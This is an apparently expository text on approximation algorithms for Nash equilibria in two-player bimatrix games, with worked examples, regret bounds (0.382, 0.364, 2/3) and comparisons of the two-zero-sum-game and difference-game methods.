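Suppose the algorithm starts from row 1 and ties go to the first column. Then j is column 1 and k is row 2. Each player earns 1/2 but could earn 1, the row player from row 2 and the column player from column 2, so both regrets are 1/2. If the algorithm starts from row 2 instead, j is column 2. Row 2 is the best response to column 2, so the algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in which both players earn 1.

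Row 2 is a good starting strategy because it guarantees the row player a payoff of 1. More generally, if the starting strategy earns at least F against every column, the row player's regret is at most (1 − q)(1 − F) instead of 1 − q. The maximin strategy x* has the highest possible F, which is v_r. The starting strategy can be mixed, since the argument for the column player only needs j to be a best response to it.

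Getting below 1/2 in general also requires a mixed start. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou point out in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2007) that no guarantee better than 1/2 is possible without strategies that use more than about log n of a player's n actions. The three-step algorithm uses two rows and one column, whereas x* can spread its probability over many rows.

### The first threshold test and its limit of 0.438

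Goldberg and Pastink compare both values with a number α. If both are at most α, the players use the low-value profile, and neither has a regret above α.

Otherwise at least one player can secure more than α. Suppose the row player can, and starts from x*. The column player chooses a best response j, so the column player has no regret at (x*, j). The row player earns more than α there, so if the best response to j earns β, the row player's regret is less than β − α, which could be as much as 1 − α. To lower it, the row player moves probability α/2 from the rows that do worst against j to the best response.

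Moving this probability may lower the payoff of column j by up to α/2 and raise the payoff of another column by up to α/2. The column player's regret was 0 before the move, so it is now at most α.

The row player still has probability 1 − α/2 on rows that earn at least α on average, and now has α/2 on a row that earns β. The row player's regret is therefore at most α if

(1 − α/2)α + (α/2)β ≥ β − α.

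This is hardest to satisfy when β = 1, where it becomes α² − 5α + 2 ≤ 0. The smallest such α is (5 − √17)/2, or about 0.438. With any lower α, the floor would also be lower, and the row player could not move enough probability to make up for it.

The limit of α/2 comes from taking probability away from selected rows. Suppose x* plays rows a and b with probability 1/2 each, and the column player's payoffs are (1, 0) in row a, (0, 1) in row b and (0, 1) in the best response r. Each column earns 1/2 against x*, so column 1 is a best response. If the row player moves 0.2 from row a to r, column 1 earns 0.3 and column 2 earns 0.7. The column player's regret for playing column 1 is then 0.4, twice the probability moved.

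If the row player takes 0.1 from each of the two rows instead, column 1 earns 0.4 and column 2 earns 0.6, so the regret is now 0.2. The rest of x* keeps its proportions, so column 1 is still a best response to it, and only the 0.2 on r can cause regret. The row player's guarantee also still holds, because the inequality above only assumes that the remaining rows earn at least α on average, which they do when all the rows of x* shrink in proportion.

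### Mixing the whole of x* with a best response

Shrinking x* in proportion leads to the algorithm that Czumaj and colleagues use for ε-Nash equilibria. In full, it is:

1. Solve (R, −R) and (−C, C) to get x*, y*, x̂, ŷ and the values v_r and v_c. If v_c is larger than v_r, swap the roles of the players.
2. If v_r ≤ (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382, return the low-value profile (x̂, y*).
3. Otherwise find a column j that is a best response to x*, and a row r that is a best response to j.
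4. Return the high-value profile (x′, j), where

x′ = x*/(2 − v_r) + r(1 − v_r)/(2 − v_r).

The two coefficients are positive and add up to 1, so x′ is a mixed strategy. It plays x* with probability 1/(2 − v_r) and r with probability (1 − v_r)/(2 − v_r).

To see where these weights come from, let q be the probability on r. Against column j, row r earns Rᵣⱼ and x* earns some amount a* that is at least v_r. The row player's regret is

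Rᵣⱼ − (1 − q)a* − qRᵣⱼ = (1 − q)(Rᵣⱼ − a*) ≤ (1 − q)(1 − v_r).

The inequality uses the cap of 1 on payoffs and the floor v_r under x*.

For the column player, compare j with any other column c. The column player's gain from switching to c is

(1 − q) × (payoff of c against x* − payoff of j against x*) + q(Cᵣ𝒸 − Cᵣⱼ).

The first bracket is at most 0 because j is a best response to x*. The second is at most 1 because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. So the column player's regret is at most q.

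Raising q lowers the row player's bound and raises the column player's. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

(1 − q)(1 − v_r) = q, which gives q = (1 − v_r)/(2 − v_r).

With this q, both regrets are at most (1 − v_r)/(2 − v_r), which is also the probability on r. If v_r were 0, x* would guarantee nothing, and both weights and the bound would be 1/2, as in the three-step algorithm. If v_r is 1, the algorithm puts no weight on r, and (x*, j) is an exact equilibrium.

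Unlike the bound for the low-value profile, this one does not hold for well-supported equilibria, because x′ still plays with positive probability some rows in x* that may earn 0 against j while r earns 1.

The low-value profile has an error of at most v_r, which rises with v_r, and the high-value profile has an error of at most (1 − v_r)/(2 − v_r), which falls with it. The best threshold is where they meet:

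v = (1 − v)/(2 − v)
v(2 − v) = 1 − v
v² − 3v + 1 = 0.

The roots are (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382 and (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618. Values lie between 0 and 1, so only the smaller root can serve as a threshold. On either side of the threshold, the algorithm returns the profile with the smaller bound, which is at most 0.382.

| v_r | Bound for the low-value profile | Weight on x* in the high-value profile | Bound for the high-value profile |
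|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A program can avoid storing the irrational threshold by checking whether v_r(2 − v_r) ≤ 1 − v_r. This test is equivalent and needs no rounding if v_r is an exact fraction.

The guarantee depends only on the larger of the two values. In the low-value profile the column player's regret is at most v_c ≤ v_r, and the bound for the high-value profile does not involve v_c. If both values are above the threshold, the algorithm could build a high-value profile around either player, but the player with the larger value gives the smaller bound. If the column player has the larger value, the players exchange roles. The row player chooses a row i that is a best response to ŷ, and the column player mixes ŷ with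 a best response to i, using v_c in the weights.

Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou reached the approximation factor 0.382 in 2007, before anyone obtained it from two separate zero-sum games. Bosse, Byrka and Markakis (2010), in *New Algorithms for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, reached the same factor with a simpler algorithm that solves a single linear program, then lowered the factor to 0.364 by tuning the algorithm.

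### The guarantee and the regret obtained

The patrol and smuggler game shows how the test works on actual payoffs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0.4 | 1, 0 |

The values are v_r = 1/2 and v_c = 2/7. Since 1/2 is above 0.382, the algorithm builds the high-value profile from x* = (1/2, 1/2). Against x*, column 1 earns 0.2 and column 2 earns 0.5, so j is column 2. The best response to column 2 is row 2. The weights are 2/3 on x* and 1/3 on row 2, so

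x′ = (2/3)(1/2, 1/2) + (1/3)(0, 1) = (1/3, 2/3).

The smuggler always takes route 2, and the patrol is there two thirds of the time. The patrol earns 2/3 but could earn 1 by always watching route 2, so its regret is 1/3. The smuggler earns 1/3 on route 2 and would earn 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27 on route 1, so the smuggler has no regret. The larger regret is 1/3, which equals the bound for v_r = 1/2.

The low-value profile is an exact equilibrium of this game, but the algorithm rejected it because its regret bound was 1/2 and the other profile's was 1/3. The test compares these bounds, which hold for any game with the same values, rather than the profiles' actual regrets in this game.

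The algorithm could have done better with other weights, even without considering the low-value profile. Let w be the weight on x*. Row 1 then has probability w/2, which is the patrol's regret against column 2. The smuggler earns w/2 from column 2 and 0.4(1 − w/2) from column 1, so its regret is 0.4 − 0.7w, or 0 if that is negative. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when w/2 = 0.4 − 0.7w, which gives w = 1/3. The patrol then plays row 1 with probability 1/6, and both regrets are 1/6, half of what the fixed weights gave.

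Deng and colleagues replace the fixed weights of every algorithm of this type with the best weights for the given game. Here that is easy because the column player's strategy stays fixed. The row player's regret is a linear function of w, and the column player's regret is the maximum of several linear functions of w, one for each column. Finding the best w is a linear program with two unknowns, w and the regret t:

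minimise t
subject to t ≥ w(Rᵣⱼ − payoff of x* against j),
t ≥ w(payoff of c against x* − payoff of j against x*) + (1 − w)(Cᵣ𝒸 − Cᵣⱼ) for every column c,
and 0 ≤ w ≤ 1.

The solution can never be worse than the fixed weights, since w = 1/(2 − v_r) is among the choices.

Letting both players mix two strategies is harder, because the regrets then contain products of the two weights. Deng and colleagues divide the possible pairs of weights into rectangles on which each player's best response stays the same, and find the lowest regret in each rectangle by checking a small set of candidate points. Their method takes time proportional to the number of payoffs. In the patrol game, mixing x* with row 2 and y* with column 2 would give the exact equilibrium, because x̂ = (2/7, 5/7) is a mix of x* with weight 4/7 and row 2 with weight 3/7.

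A simpler calculation gives a weight that falls between the fixed one and the best one. Let a be the row player's regret at (x*, j) and d the column player's regret at (r, j). With weight w on x*, the row player's regret is wa and the column player's regret is at most (1 − w)d. These are equal at w = d/(a + d), and both regrets are then at most

ad/(a + d).

In the patrol game, a is 1/2 and d is 0.4, so w is 4/9 and the regret is 2/9, which is between 1/6 and 1/3.

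| Profile in the patrol game | Row player's regret | Column player's regret |
|---|---|---|
| High-value, weight 2/3 on x* (fixed by v_r) | 1/3 | 0 |
| High-value, weight 4/9 on x* (from a and d) | 2/9 | 4/45 |
| High-value, weight 1/3 on x* (best) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Low-value | 0 | 0 |

The same expression gives the guarantees in this section. It increases with both a and d, so the worst case has each as large as possible. For the three-step algorithm, only the payoff scale limits a and d, so both can be 1 and the bound is 1/2. For the high-value profile, the payoff that x* guarantees limits a to 1 − v_r while d can still be 1, so the bound is (1 − v_r)/(2 − v_r). Deng and colleagues automated this kind of calculation. Their program treats the regrets at a few pairs of strategies as variables, constrains them with the inequalities that an algorithm ensures, and searches for the values that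 make the best mixture as bad as possible. On a laptop, it recovered the guarantee of the three-step algorithm in 0.06 seconds and that of Czumaj and colleagues' algorithm in 3.38 seconds.

Regret rarely seems to come close to the guarantee in random games. Deng and colleagues cite a study of the algorithm of Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis, which guarantees a regret of at most about 0.339. The study tested two million randomly generated games, and the regret reached a third of the guarantee in only two of them. Payoffs in an application can have structure that brings a game closer to the worst case, but the experiment supports computing the regret of a profile instead of relying on the bound.

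### A game with low values

In this game both values are below the threshold:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's number. The value v_r is 1/3, and x* and y* both put probability 1/3 on each action. To minimize the column player's payoff, the row player must limit the payoffs from columns 1 and 2. If row 1 has probability p, the column player earns p from column 1 and (1 − p)/2 from column 2. Both payoffs are 1/3 at p = 1/3, so v_c is also 1/3. The row player can split the remaining 2/3 between rows 2 and 3 in any way, so one solution is x̂ = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

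The larger value, 1/3, is below 0.382, so the algorithm returns (x̂, y*) with a guarantee of 1/3. Against y*, every row earns 1/3, so the row player has no regret. Against x̂, columns 1 and 2 earn 1/3 and column 3 earns 0. The column player plays all three with equal probability and earns 2/9, a regret of 1/9. This regret comes entirely from column 3, which y* uses because it limits the row player's payoff, even though it gives the column player 0 in every row.

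The high-value profile with its fixed weights does worse, with a bound of (2/3)/(5/3) = 0.4. Columns 1 and 2 tie as best responses to x*. If j is column 1, then r is row 1, and the weights are 3/5 on x* and 2/5 on row 1. The row player then chooses row 1 with probability 3/5 and has a regret of 2/5, while the column player has no regret. With the best weight, 0 on x*, the profile becomes row 1 with column 1, an exact equilibrium that gives both players a payoff of 1. If j is column 2, the best weight leads to row 2 with column 2, also an exact equilibrium.

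### When the low-value profile plays a dominated row

The test can also reject a high-value profile that is an exact equilibrium:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.38, 1 | 0.38, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Row 1 pays the row player 0.38 more than row 2 whatever the column player does, so the row player should never play row 2. But v_r is 0.38, just under the threshold, so the algorithm returns the low-value profile. In that profile x̂ is row 2, because row 2 holds the column player to 0. The row player earns 0 and has a regret of 0.38, which equals the bound. The high-value profile would have been row 1 with column 1, an exact equilibrium, but its bound of 0.62/1.62 ≈ 0.383 is slightly higher than 0.38.

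Rescaling the payoffs before the test fixes this. The column minima of R are already 0, and dividing by the largest entry turns row 1 into (1, 1), so v_r becomes 1. In C, subtracting each row's minimum leaves only zeros, so v_c is 0. The algorithm then builds the high-value profile with a weight of 1 on x* and returns row 1 with either column, which is an exact equilibrium in both cases.

Rescaling does not prevent every failure of this kind. Change the row player's payoff in row 1, column 2 to 1 and the column player's payoff there to 0:

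| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.38, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Every column of R and every row of C now has a minimum of 0, and both matrices have a largest entry of 1, so rescaling changes nothing. Replacing 0.38 with 1/2 gives the earlier example of a low-value profile that reaches its bound. Since 0.38 is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the low-value profile, and the row player again has a regret of 0.38. The high-value profile, row 1 with column 1, is again an exact equilibrium.

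As a simple precaution, one can compute both profiles regardless of the test result and return the one with the smaller actual regret. The only additional work is finding two best responses and multiplying the matrices by a few strategies, which takes far less time than solving the linear programs. The returned profile's regret is never larger than that of the profile the threshold selects, so the guarantee of 0.382 still holds. In all four games above, the better of the two profiles is an exact equilibrium when the high-value profile uses the best weight.

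This precaution does not lower the guarantee, however. In the following game both profiles are bad:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.38, 0.99 | 0.38, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row 1 guarantees the row player 0.38 and column 1 limits the row player to 0.38, so v_r is 0.38 and x* is row 1. Row 2 limits the column player to 0, so x̂ is row 2. In the low-value profile, the row player earns 0 but could earn 0.38 by deviating.

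For the high-value profile, column 2 is the best response to row 1, and row 3 is the best response to column 2. The fixed weights, about 0.617 on row 1 and 0.383 on row 3, give the row player a regret of 0.383 and the column player a regret of 0.377. The best weights put 0.387 on row 3 and reduce the larger regret only slightly, to 0.380. Rescaling does not help either, because it changes the column player's payoffs in row 1 to 0 and 0.01 but leaves x*, x̂, j, r and all the regrets the same.

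The profile (x*, y*) works much better in this game. The row player has no regret there in any game, since x* is a best response to y*. Here x* is row 1, where the column player's two payoffs differ by 0.01, so the column player's regret is at most 0.01. In other games the column player may have a large regret at (x*, y*), since neither strategy depends on C.

Adding this profile to the list of candidates takes almost no extra computation, but it does not improve the proven guarantee. Deng and colleagues' calculation for Czumaj and colleagues' algorithm covers mixtures of x̂, x* and r for the row player with mixtures of y* and j for the column player. These include (x*, y*), and the resulting bound is still 0.381966. The calculation uses only a few inequalities between the regrets, so there may be no actual game as bad as the worst case it finds, and the true worst case for the best of all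 these mixtures could be lower.

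## Solving one game built from payoff differences instead

The threshold test solves two zero-sum games, each using only one player's payoffs. Bosse and colleagues solve a single game that uses both players' payoffs, the difference game (R − C, C − R). Each player receives their own payoff minus the other's, so each tries to earn more than the other. The idea came from Spyros Kontogiannis and Paul Spirakis, who had used similar games to look for well-supported equilibria.

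Write D = R − C, and let (x, y) be a solution of the difference game, with x a maximin strategy and y a minimax strategy for D. These generally differ from x* and y*, which come from R alone. The algorithm is:

1. Solve the difference game to get (x, y).
2. Compute both players' regrets at (x, y) in the original game (R, C). Call the larger one g₁ and the smaller one g₂. If the larger regret belongs to the column player, swap the roles of the players.
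3. If g₁ ≤ (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382, return (x, y).
4. Otherwise find a row r that is a best response to y, and a column b that is a best response to r. The row player plays r. The column player plays y with probability 1/(2 − g₁) and b with probability (1 − g₁)/(2 − g₁).

### Why the threshold applies to a regret

In each of the two separate games, the value is an upper limit on what a player can earn against one strategy and a lower limit on what the player earns with another. The value of the difference game is the lead that the row player can secure over the column player. It sets neither limit, and it does not limit how much either player could gain by deviating.

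Suppose the two players have identical payoffs, so that R = C. Then every entry of D is 0, so the value is 0 and every pair of strategies solves the difference game. Some of these pairs may be exact equilibria, while at others both players may earn 0 when a switch would give them 1. The value is the same for all of them, so the algorithm has to measure the regrets of the solution it found, which takes only two best-response computations.

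A small g₁ means (x, y) is already good enough. A large g₁ is also useful, because it guarantees the column player a high payoff after the row player switches to r.

### Why the column player gains when the row player switches

Since x and y solve the difference game, no row earns more than x against y in that game. For row r this means

(Ry)ᵣ − (Cy)ᵣ ≤ xᵀRy − xᵀCy.

Moving the terms in R to one side and those in C to the other gives

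(Cy)ᵣ − xᵀCy ≥ (Ry)ᵣ − xᵀRy.

The right side is the row player's gain from switching from x to r while the column player keeps y. Since r is a best response to y, this gain is the row player's regret g₁. The left side is the column player's gain from the same switch. The column player therefore gains at least g₁ when the row player switches. Payoffs are nonnegative, so the column player earned at least 0 before, and

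(Cy)ᵣ ≥ g₁.

This holds because the row player of the difference game maximizes their lead over the column player. If switching to r raised the row player's payoff by more than the column player's, it would increase the lead, and x would not have been optimal. When the column player has the larger regret, the same argument uses the other half of the optimality condition.

The bound now follows much as it did for the high-value profile. Let δ be the probability with which the column player plays b. The row player plays r, which is a best response to y, so another row can do better only when the column player plays b, and then by at most 1. The row player's regret is at most δ. The column player's best response to r is b, so the column player loses something only when playing y. The column player's regret is

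(1 − δ)(Cᵣ_b − (Cy)ᵣ) ≤ (1 − δ)(1 − g₁).

The two bounds are equal when δ = (1 − g₁)/(2 − g₁), and both regrets are then at most (1 − g₁)/(2 − g₁). This is the earlier formula with g₁ in place of v_r. As before, the best threshold solves v² − 3v + 1 = 0, and the guarantee is 0.382.

The proof discards c = xᵀCy, the column player's payoff before the switch. The column player earns at least g₁ + c at (r, y), so a program can replace g₁ with g₁ + c in the weights and get a smaller bound with no extra computation.

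### Two worked examples

For the two friends, D has rows (1/2, 0) and (0, −1/2). In this game, the row player's best choice is the concert whatever the column player does, and the column player's best choice is the match. In the solution, each friend goes alone to their favourite place and earns 0. Each could earn 1/2 by joining the other, so both regrets are 1/2, above the threshold. The row player's best response to the match is the match, which gives the column player 1, more than the guaranteed 1/2. The column player's best response is also the match, so the algorithm returns an exact equilibrium.

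In the patrol and smuggler game, D has rows (1, −1) and (−0.4, 1). A patrol that chooses route 1 with probability p has a lead of 1.4p − 0.4 against route 1 and 1 − 2p against route 2. The two leads are equal at p = 7/17, so x = (7/17, 10/17). The same calculation for the smuggler gives y = (10/17, 7/17).

Against y, the patrol earns 10/17 on route 1 and 7/17 on route 2. Playing x, it earns 140/289, which is 30/289 less than on route 1. Against x, the smuggler earns 4/17 on route 1 and 7/17 on route 2. Playing y, the smuggler earns 89/289, which is 30/289 less than on route 2. Both regrets are about 0.104, so the algorithm returns (x, y). If the patrol switched to route 1, its payoff would rise by 30/289, and so would the smuggler's, from 89/289 to 119/289. The gains are equal because x uses both rows, so both rows must give the same payoff against y in the difference game.

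The regret of 0.104 is lower than the 1/3 of the profile that the two-game test returned. But that game has an exact equilibrium, which the difference game missed because of the way the payoffs are written. To see this, multiply the patrol's payoffs by 0.7 and add 0.3 to them in column 1. Then add 0.3 to the smuggler's payoffs in row 2:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
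| Row 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 |

These changes multiply the patrol's regret by 0.7 at every pair of strategies and leave the smuggler's unchanged, so the equilibria stay the same. The payoffs in each cell now add up to 1, so D is 2R minus a constant, and solving the difference game is the same as solving a zero-sum game. Its solution, x = (2/7, 5/7) and y = (1/2, 1/2), is the exact equilibrium.

Multiplying R by a positive number does not change x* or y*, but it does change the solution of the difference game, because it gives the row player's payoff a different weight in the difference. For games that are strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, Heyman and Gupta's test finds the right multiplier. For other games, a program can solve the difference game under several scalings and keep the profile with the smallest regret in the original payoffs. The guarantee still holds as long as the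 original scaling is among them.

### Lowering the bound to 0.364

The first algorithm has a regret of at most 1/3 when g₁ is at most 1/3, because it returns (x, y), and when g₁ is at least 1/2, because (1 − g₁)/(2 − g₁) is then at most 1/3. Its regret can exceed 1/3 only when g₁ is between 1/3 and 1/2. To improve the guarantee, Bosse and colleagues changed the algorithm for part of this range, from 1/3 to β ≈ 0.445.

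In the first algorithm, the row player plays either x or r. In the tuned algorithm, the row player plays r with probability δ₁ and x otherwise. The column player then finds a best response b to this mixture and plays b with probability δ₂ and y otherwise.

Two inequalities limit the regrets. The first is (Cy)ᵣ ≥ g₁, as before. The second is its mirror image, that x earns at least h against b, where h is the column player's gain from switching from y to b when the row player plays x. This holds because the row player must also gain at least h from the switch. Otherwise the switch would reduce the row player's lead, and y would not be optimal. Since h is a gain from deviating at (x, y), it is at most g₂, and therefore at most g₁.

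The row player's regret comes from playing x against y, which costs g₁, and from playing against b, where the mixture earns at least (1 − δ₁)h and the best row earns at most 1. It is at most

(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₁)g₁ + δ₂(1 − (1 − δ₁)h).

The column player's regret comes only from playing y instead of b. This costs h against x and at most 1 − g₁ against r, so the regret is at most

(1 − δ₂)((1 − δ₁)h + δ₁(1 − g₁)).

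The algorithm sets δ₂ so that these are equal:

δ₂ = (δ₁ − g₁ + (1 − δ₁)h)/(1 + δ₁ − g₁),

or 0 if this is negative. The resulting bound rises with h, so the worst case is h = g₁. The best δ₁ for that case is

δ₁ = (1 − g₁)(−1 + √(1 + 1/(1 − 2g₁) − 1/g₁)).

This weight is 0 at g₁ = 1/3 and rises to 1 at g₁ = β, so it joins the two branches of the first algorithm without a jump. Above β, the tuned algorithm does the same thing as the first.

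| g₁ | Bound of the first algorithm | Weight δ₁ on r after tuning | Bound after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.361 |
| 0.408 | 0.372 | 0.592 | 0.364 |
| 0.445 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.357 |
| 0.500 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 |

The tuned bound is largest at g₁ = 1/√6 ≈ 0.408, where it equals 1/2 − 1/(3√6) ≈ 0.364. Bosse and colleagues prove that no other choice of δ₁ gives a lower worst case from these two bounds. The improvement of 0.018 lengthened the analysis from one page to six, by the count of Deng and colleagues. Their program computed the same 0.364 numerically in about eight minutes, compared with five seconds for the first algorithm.

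The bound of 0.364 is tight, as this game from Bosse and colleagues shows, with α = 1/√6:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | α, α | α, α |
| Row 2 | α, α | 0, 1 | 1, 1/2 |
| Row 3 | α, α | 1, 1/2 | 0, 1 |

In D, row 1 and column 1 contain only zeros, so row 1 with column 1 is a solution. Each player earns 0 there but could earn α by deviating, so g₁ = g₂ = α. Rows 2 and 3 are both best responses to column 1. If r is row 2, the row player plays row 1 with probability 0.408 and row 2 with probability 0.592. The column player's best response to this mix is column 2, and the column player plays column 1 with probability 0.704 and column 2 with probability 0.296. Both regrets are then 0.364. The first algorithm gives 0.372 in this game. If α is just above 0.382, it gives almost exactly 0.382, so its guarantee is also tight.

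The example depends on which solution the linear program returns. Row 1 with an equal mix of columns 2 and 3 also solves the difference game. At that profile the column player has no regret, and the row player gets 0.408 when 0.5 was available, a regret of 0.092. The algorithm could return either this solution or the bad one, since both are optimal for D.

Tsaknakis and Spirakis soon improved on 0.364 with a method that reduces the regrets by descent. Li and Li report that Davit Gondauri still used the mixing idea in a 2026 preprint, combining it with a later descent algorithm to get below 1/3 by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The preprint prompted Li and Li to look for a larger improvement.

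### One game or two

Solving the difference game takes one linear program, while solving the separate games takes two of about the same size, so the difference game at most halves the running time. When one algorithm has access to both payoff matrices, the better guarantee, 0.364 instead of 0.382, is the stronger reason to use the difference game.

The two separate games are the better choice when each player knows only their own payoffs, because neither player can write down D alone. They also avoid having to decide how to scale one player's payoffs against the other's. When both values are low, that is enough to establish that the low-value profile is good, before any best response is computed. The difference game gives no such information until the algorithm has measured the regrets.

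Both methods tolerate inexact solutions. Suppose (x, y) solves the difference game only up to an error η, so that a row may earn up to η more than x against y. The inequality then becomes (Cy)ᵣ ≥ g₁ − η, and the regret bound rises by at most η. Fearnley and Savani (2013), in *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries*, use this tolerance for games whose payoffs are initially unknown and must be queried one cell at a time, for example by running an experiment. For a game with k actions per player, their algorithm finds a profile with regret at most 0.382 + ε using a number of queries that grows like k log k/ε². They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a constant error below 1/2 without querying a fixed fraction of all k² cells, so an algorithm needs randomisation to reach this regret with so few queries.

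The saving comes with a chance of failure. The method is proven to succeed with probability at least (1 − k^(−1/8))(1 − 2/k)², which is only about 0.58 for k = 1,000. One can repeat the run and estimate the regret of each result by sampling more payoffs.

*An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games* (Fearnley, Igwe and Savani, 2015) tested both algorithms of Bosse and colleagues on games with up to 2,000 actions per player. The descent method of Tsaknakis and Spirakis usually found better approximate equilibria but was usually the slowest. An algorithm that solves one linear program therefore makes sense when all payoffs are known, computing time is the concern and a moderate regret is good enough.

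### The earlier method of guessing an equilibrium's payoffs

Daskalakis and colleagues had reached 0.382 without solving a zero-sum game. If the payoffs v_R and v_C that the players get at some Nash equilibrium were known, a linear program could find a strategy y that holds every row to at most v_R and a strategy x that holds every column to at most v_C, and the profile (x, y) would have regret at most the larger of v_R and v_C. These payoffs are not the values v_r and v_c, and they are usually unknown, so their algorithm tries all pairs of multiples of ε between 0 and 1.

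When the payoffs are high, the algorithm also needs strategies that earn a lot, which it finds by guessing a list of 4/ε² rows and a list of 4/ε² columns, with repetitions allowed. Let α be the strategy that picks a row from the first list at random and β the strategy that picks a column from the second. A suitable pair of lists exists because a random sample from the equilibrium strategies gives approximately the equilibrium payoffs with positive probability. For each guess, the linear program looks for x and y with the added constraint that, up to a small error, each player gets at least their guessed payoff at (α, β), (α, y) and (x, β).

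Let v be the larger of the two guessed payoffs. If v is below 1/3, the algorithm returns (x, y). Otherwise both players mix, with probability δ = 3/2 − 1/(2v) on the guessed strategies α and β. Ignoring the small errors, a player with guessed payoff v earns at least v unless both players use x and y, which happens with probability (1 − δ)², so the player's payoff is at least v(1 − (1 − δ)²). A best response earns at most 1 against the guessed part of the opponent's strategy and at most v against the rest, so at most δ + (1 − δ)v. The difference between the two is

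3/2 − (5v + 1/v)/4,

which is largest at v = 1/√5 ≈ 0.447, where it equals (3 − √5)/2. By the same reasoning, a player with a lower guessed payoff w has a regret of at most δ + w((1 − δ)² − δ). For v up to 1/√5 this is no larger than the other player's bound. For larger v it can be larger, and even exceed 0.382, but a small change to the weight prevents this. If δ stays at (3 − √5)/2 for all v above 1/√5, then (1 − δ)² equals δ, and both regrets are at most 0.382 whatever the guessed payoffs are. So the guarantee is the same 0.382 although the threshold is 1/3, and the worst case lies above the threshold instead of at it.

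The running time grows like n raised to a multiple of 1/ε², which is polynomial for any fixed ε but impractical. With ε = 0.1, each list has 400 entries, and a game with 100 rows has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists of rows.

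## When every action played must be nearly optimal

In the patrol and smuggler game, the high-value profile has a regret of only 1/3, but its error as a well-supported equilibrium is 1. The smuggler always takes route 2, so the patrol earns 1 by watching route 2 and 0 by watching route 1, yet it sometimes watches route 1. The error stays at 1 as long as the patrol watches route 1 with any positive probability. If the patrol never watches route 1, the smuggler earns 0 on route 2 but could earn 0.4 on route 1, so the error is 0.4.

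Any high-value profile can have this problem, because mixing x* with a best response makes the bad rows of x* rarer without removing them.

Actions that are far from optimal can be removed from an approximate equilibrium afterwards, but this increases the error. Suppose both players have regret at most δ. Then each player puts probability at most δ/k on actions that fall more than k below the best response, since otherwise these actions alone would give the player regret above δ. Both players now move this probability to their remaining actions. When a player moves probability p, the difference between any two of the opponent's payoffs changes by at most 2p, so each remaining action is within k + 2δ/k of a best response. The best choice is k = √(2δ), which gives an error of √(8δ). Chen and colleagues showed that fast algorithms for every constant error exist under both notions or under neither,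 because of this conversion. The conversion is useless for the errors that algorithms reach today, since it turns a regret of 0.30954 into an error of 1.57, and an error of 1/2 would need a regret of 1/32.

Algorithms for well-supported equilibria therefore have to control which actions the players use. The row player's error depends on the column player's probabilities, but only on the list of rows the row player uses and not on how often each one comes up. Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2012), in *Approximate Well-supported Nash Equilibria Below Two-thirds*, turn this into a linear program. Given a set S of rows and a set T of columns, it is

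minimise ε
subject to (Ry)ₖ − (Ry)ᵢ ≤ ε for every row k and every row i in S,
where y is a mixed strategy that uses only columns in T.

A corresponding program finds x. The two programs together give a pair at least as good as any well-supported equilibrium with exactly these supports. Finding good supports is the hard part, because their number grows exponentially with the number of actions.

### A guarantee of 2/3 from two zero-sum games

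Czumaj and colleagues find suitable supports with the same two zero-sum games as before:

1. Solve (R, −R) and (−C, C). If v_c is larger than v_r, swap the roles of the players.
2. If v_r ≤ 2/3, return the low-value profile (x̂, y*).
3. Otherwise, if every column earns at most 2/3 against x*, return (x*, y*).
4. Otherwise let j be a best response to x*. Find a row i with Rᵢⱼ > 1/3 and Cᵢⱼ > 1/3, and return (i, j).

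In step 2, no action of either player earns more than 2/3, so none can be more than 2/3 below a best response.

In step 3, the same bound covers the column player but not the row player, whose best response to y* earns v_r, which is now above 2/3. Czumaj and colleagues treat the row player "much like in the previous case", which leaves a gap. The argument they omit is that x* is a best response to y* in (R, −R), so every row that x* uses earns exactly v_r against y*, and the row player's error is zero.

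Step 4 needs a row that gives both players more than 1/3 in column j. To find one, we draw a row i at random from x* and call 1 − Rᵢⱼ the row player's shortfall. Its average is below 1/3 because x* earns more than 2/3 against j. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average m is at least s with probability at most m/s, so the shortfall is at least 2/3 with probability below 1/2. The same bound holds for the column player's shortfall, because step 3 failed and column j therefore gives the column player more than 2/3 on average. The probability that at least one shortfall reaches 2/3 is then below 1, so some row gives both players more than 1/3. Neither player could earn more than 1 by switching, so the error is below 2/3.

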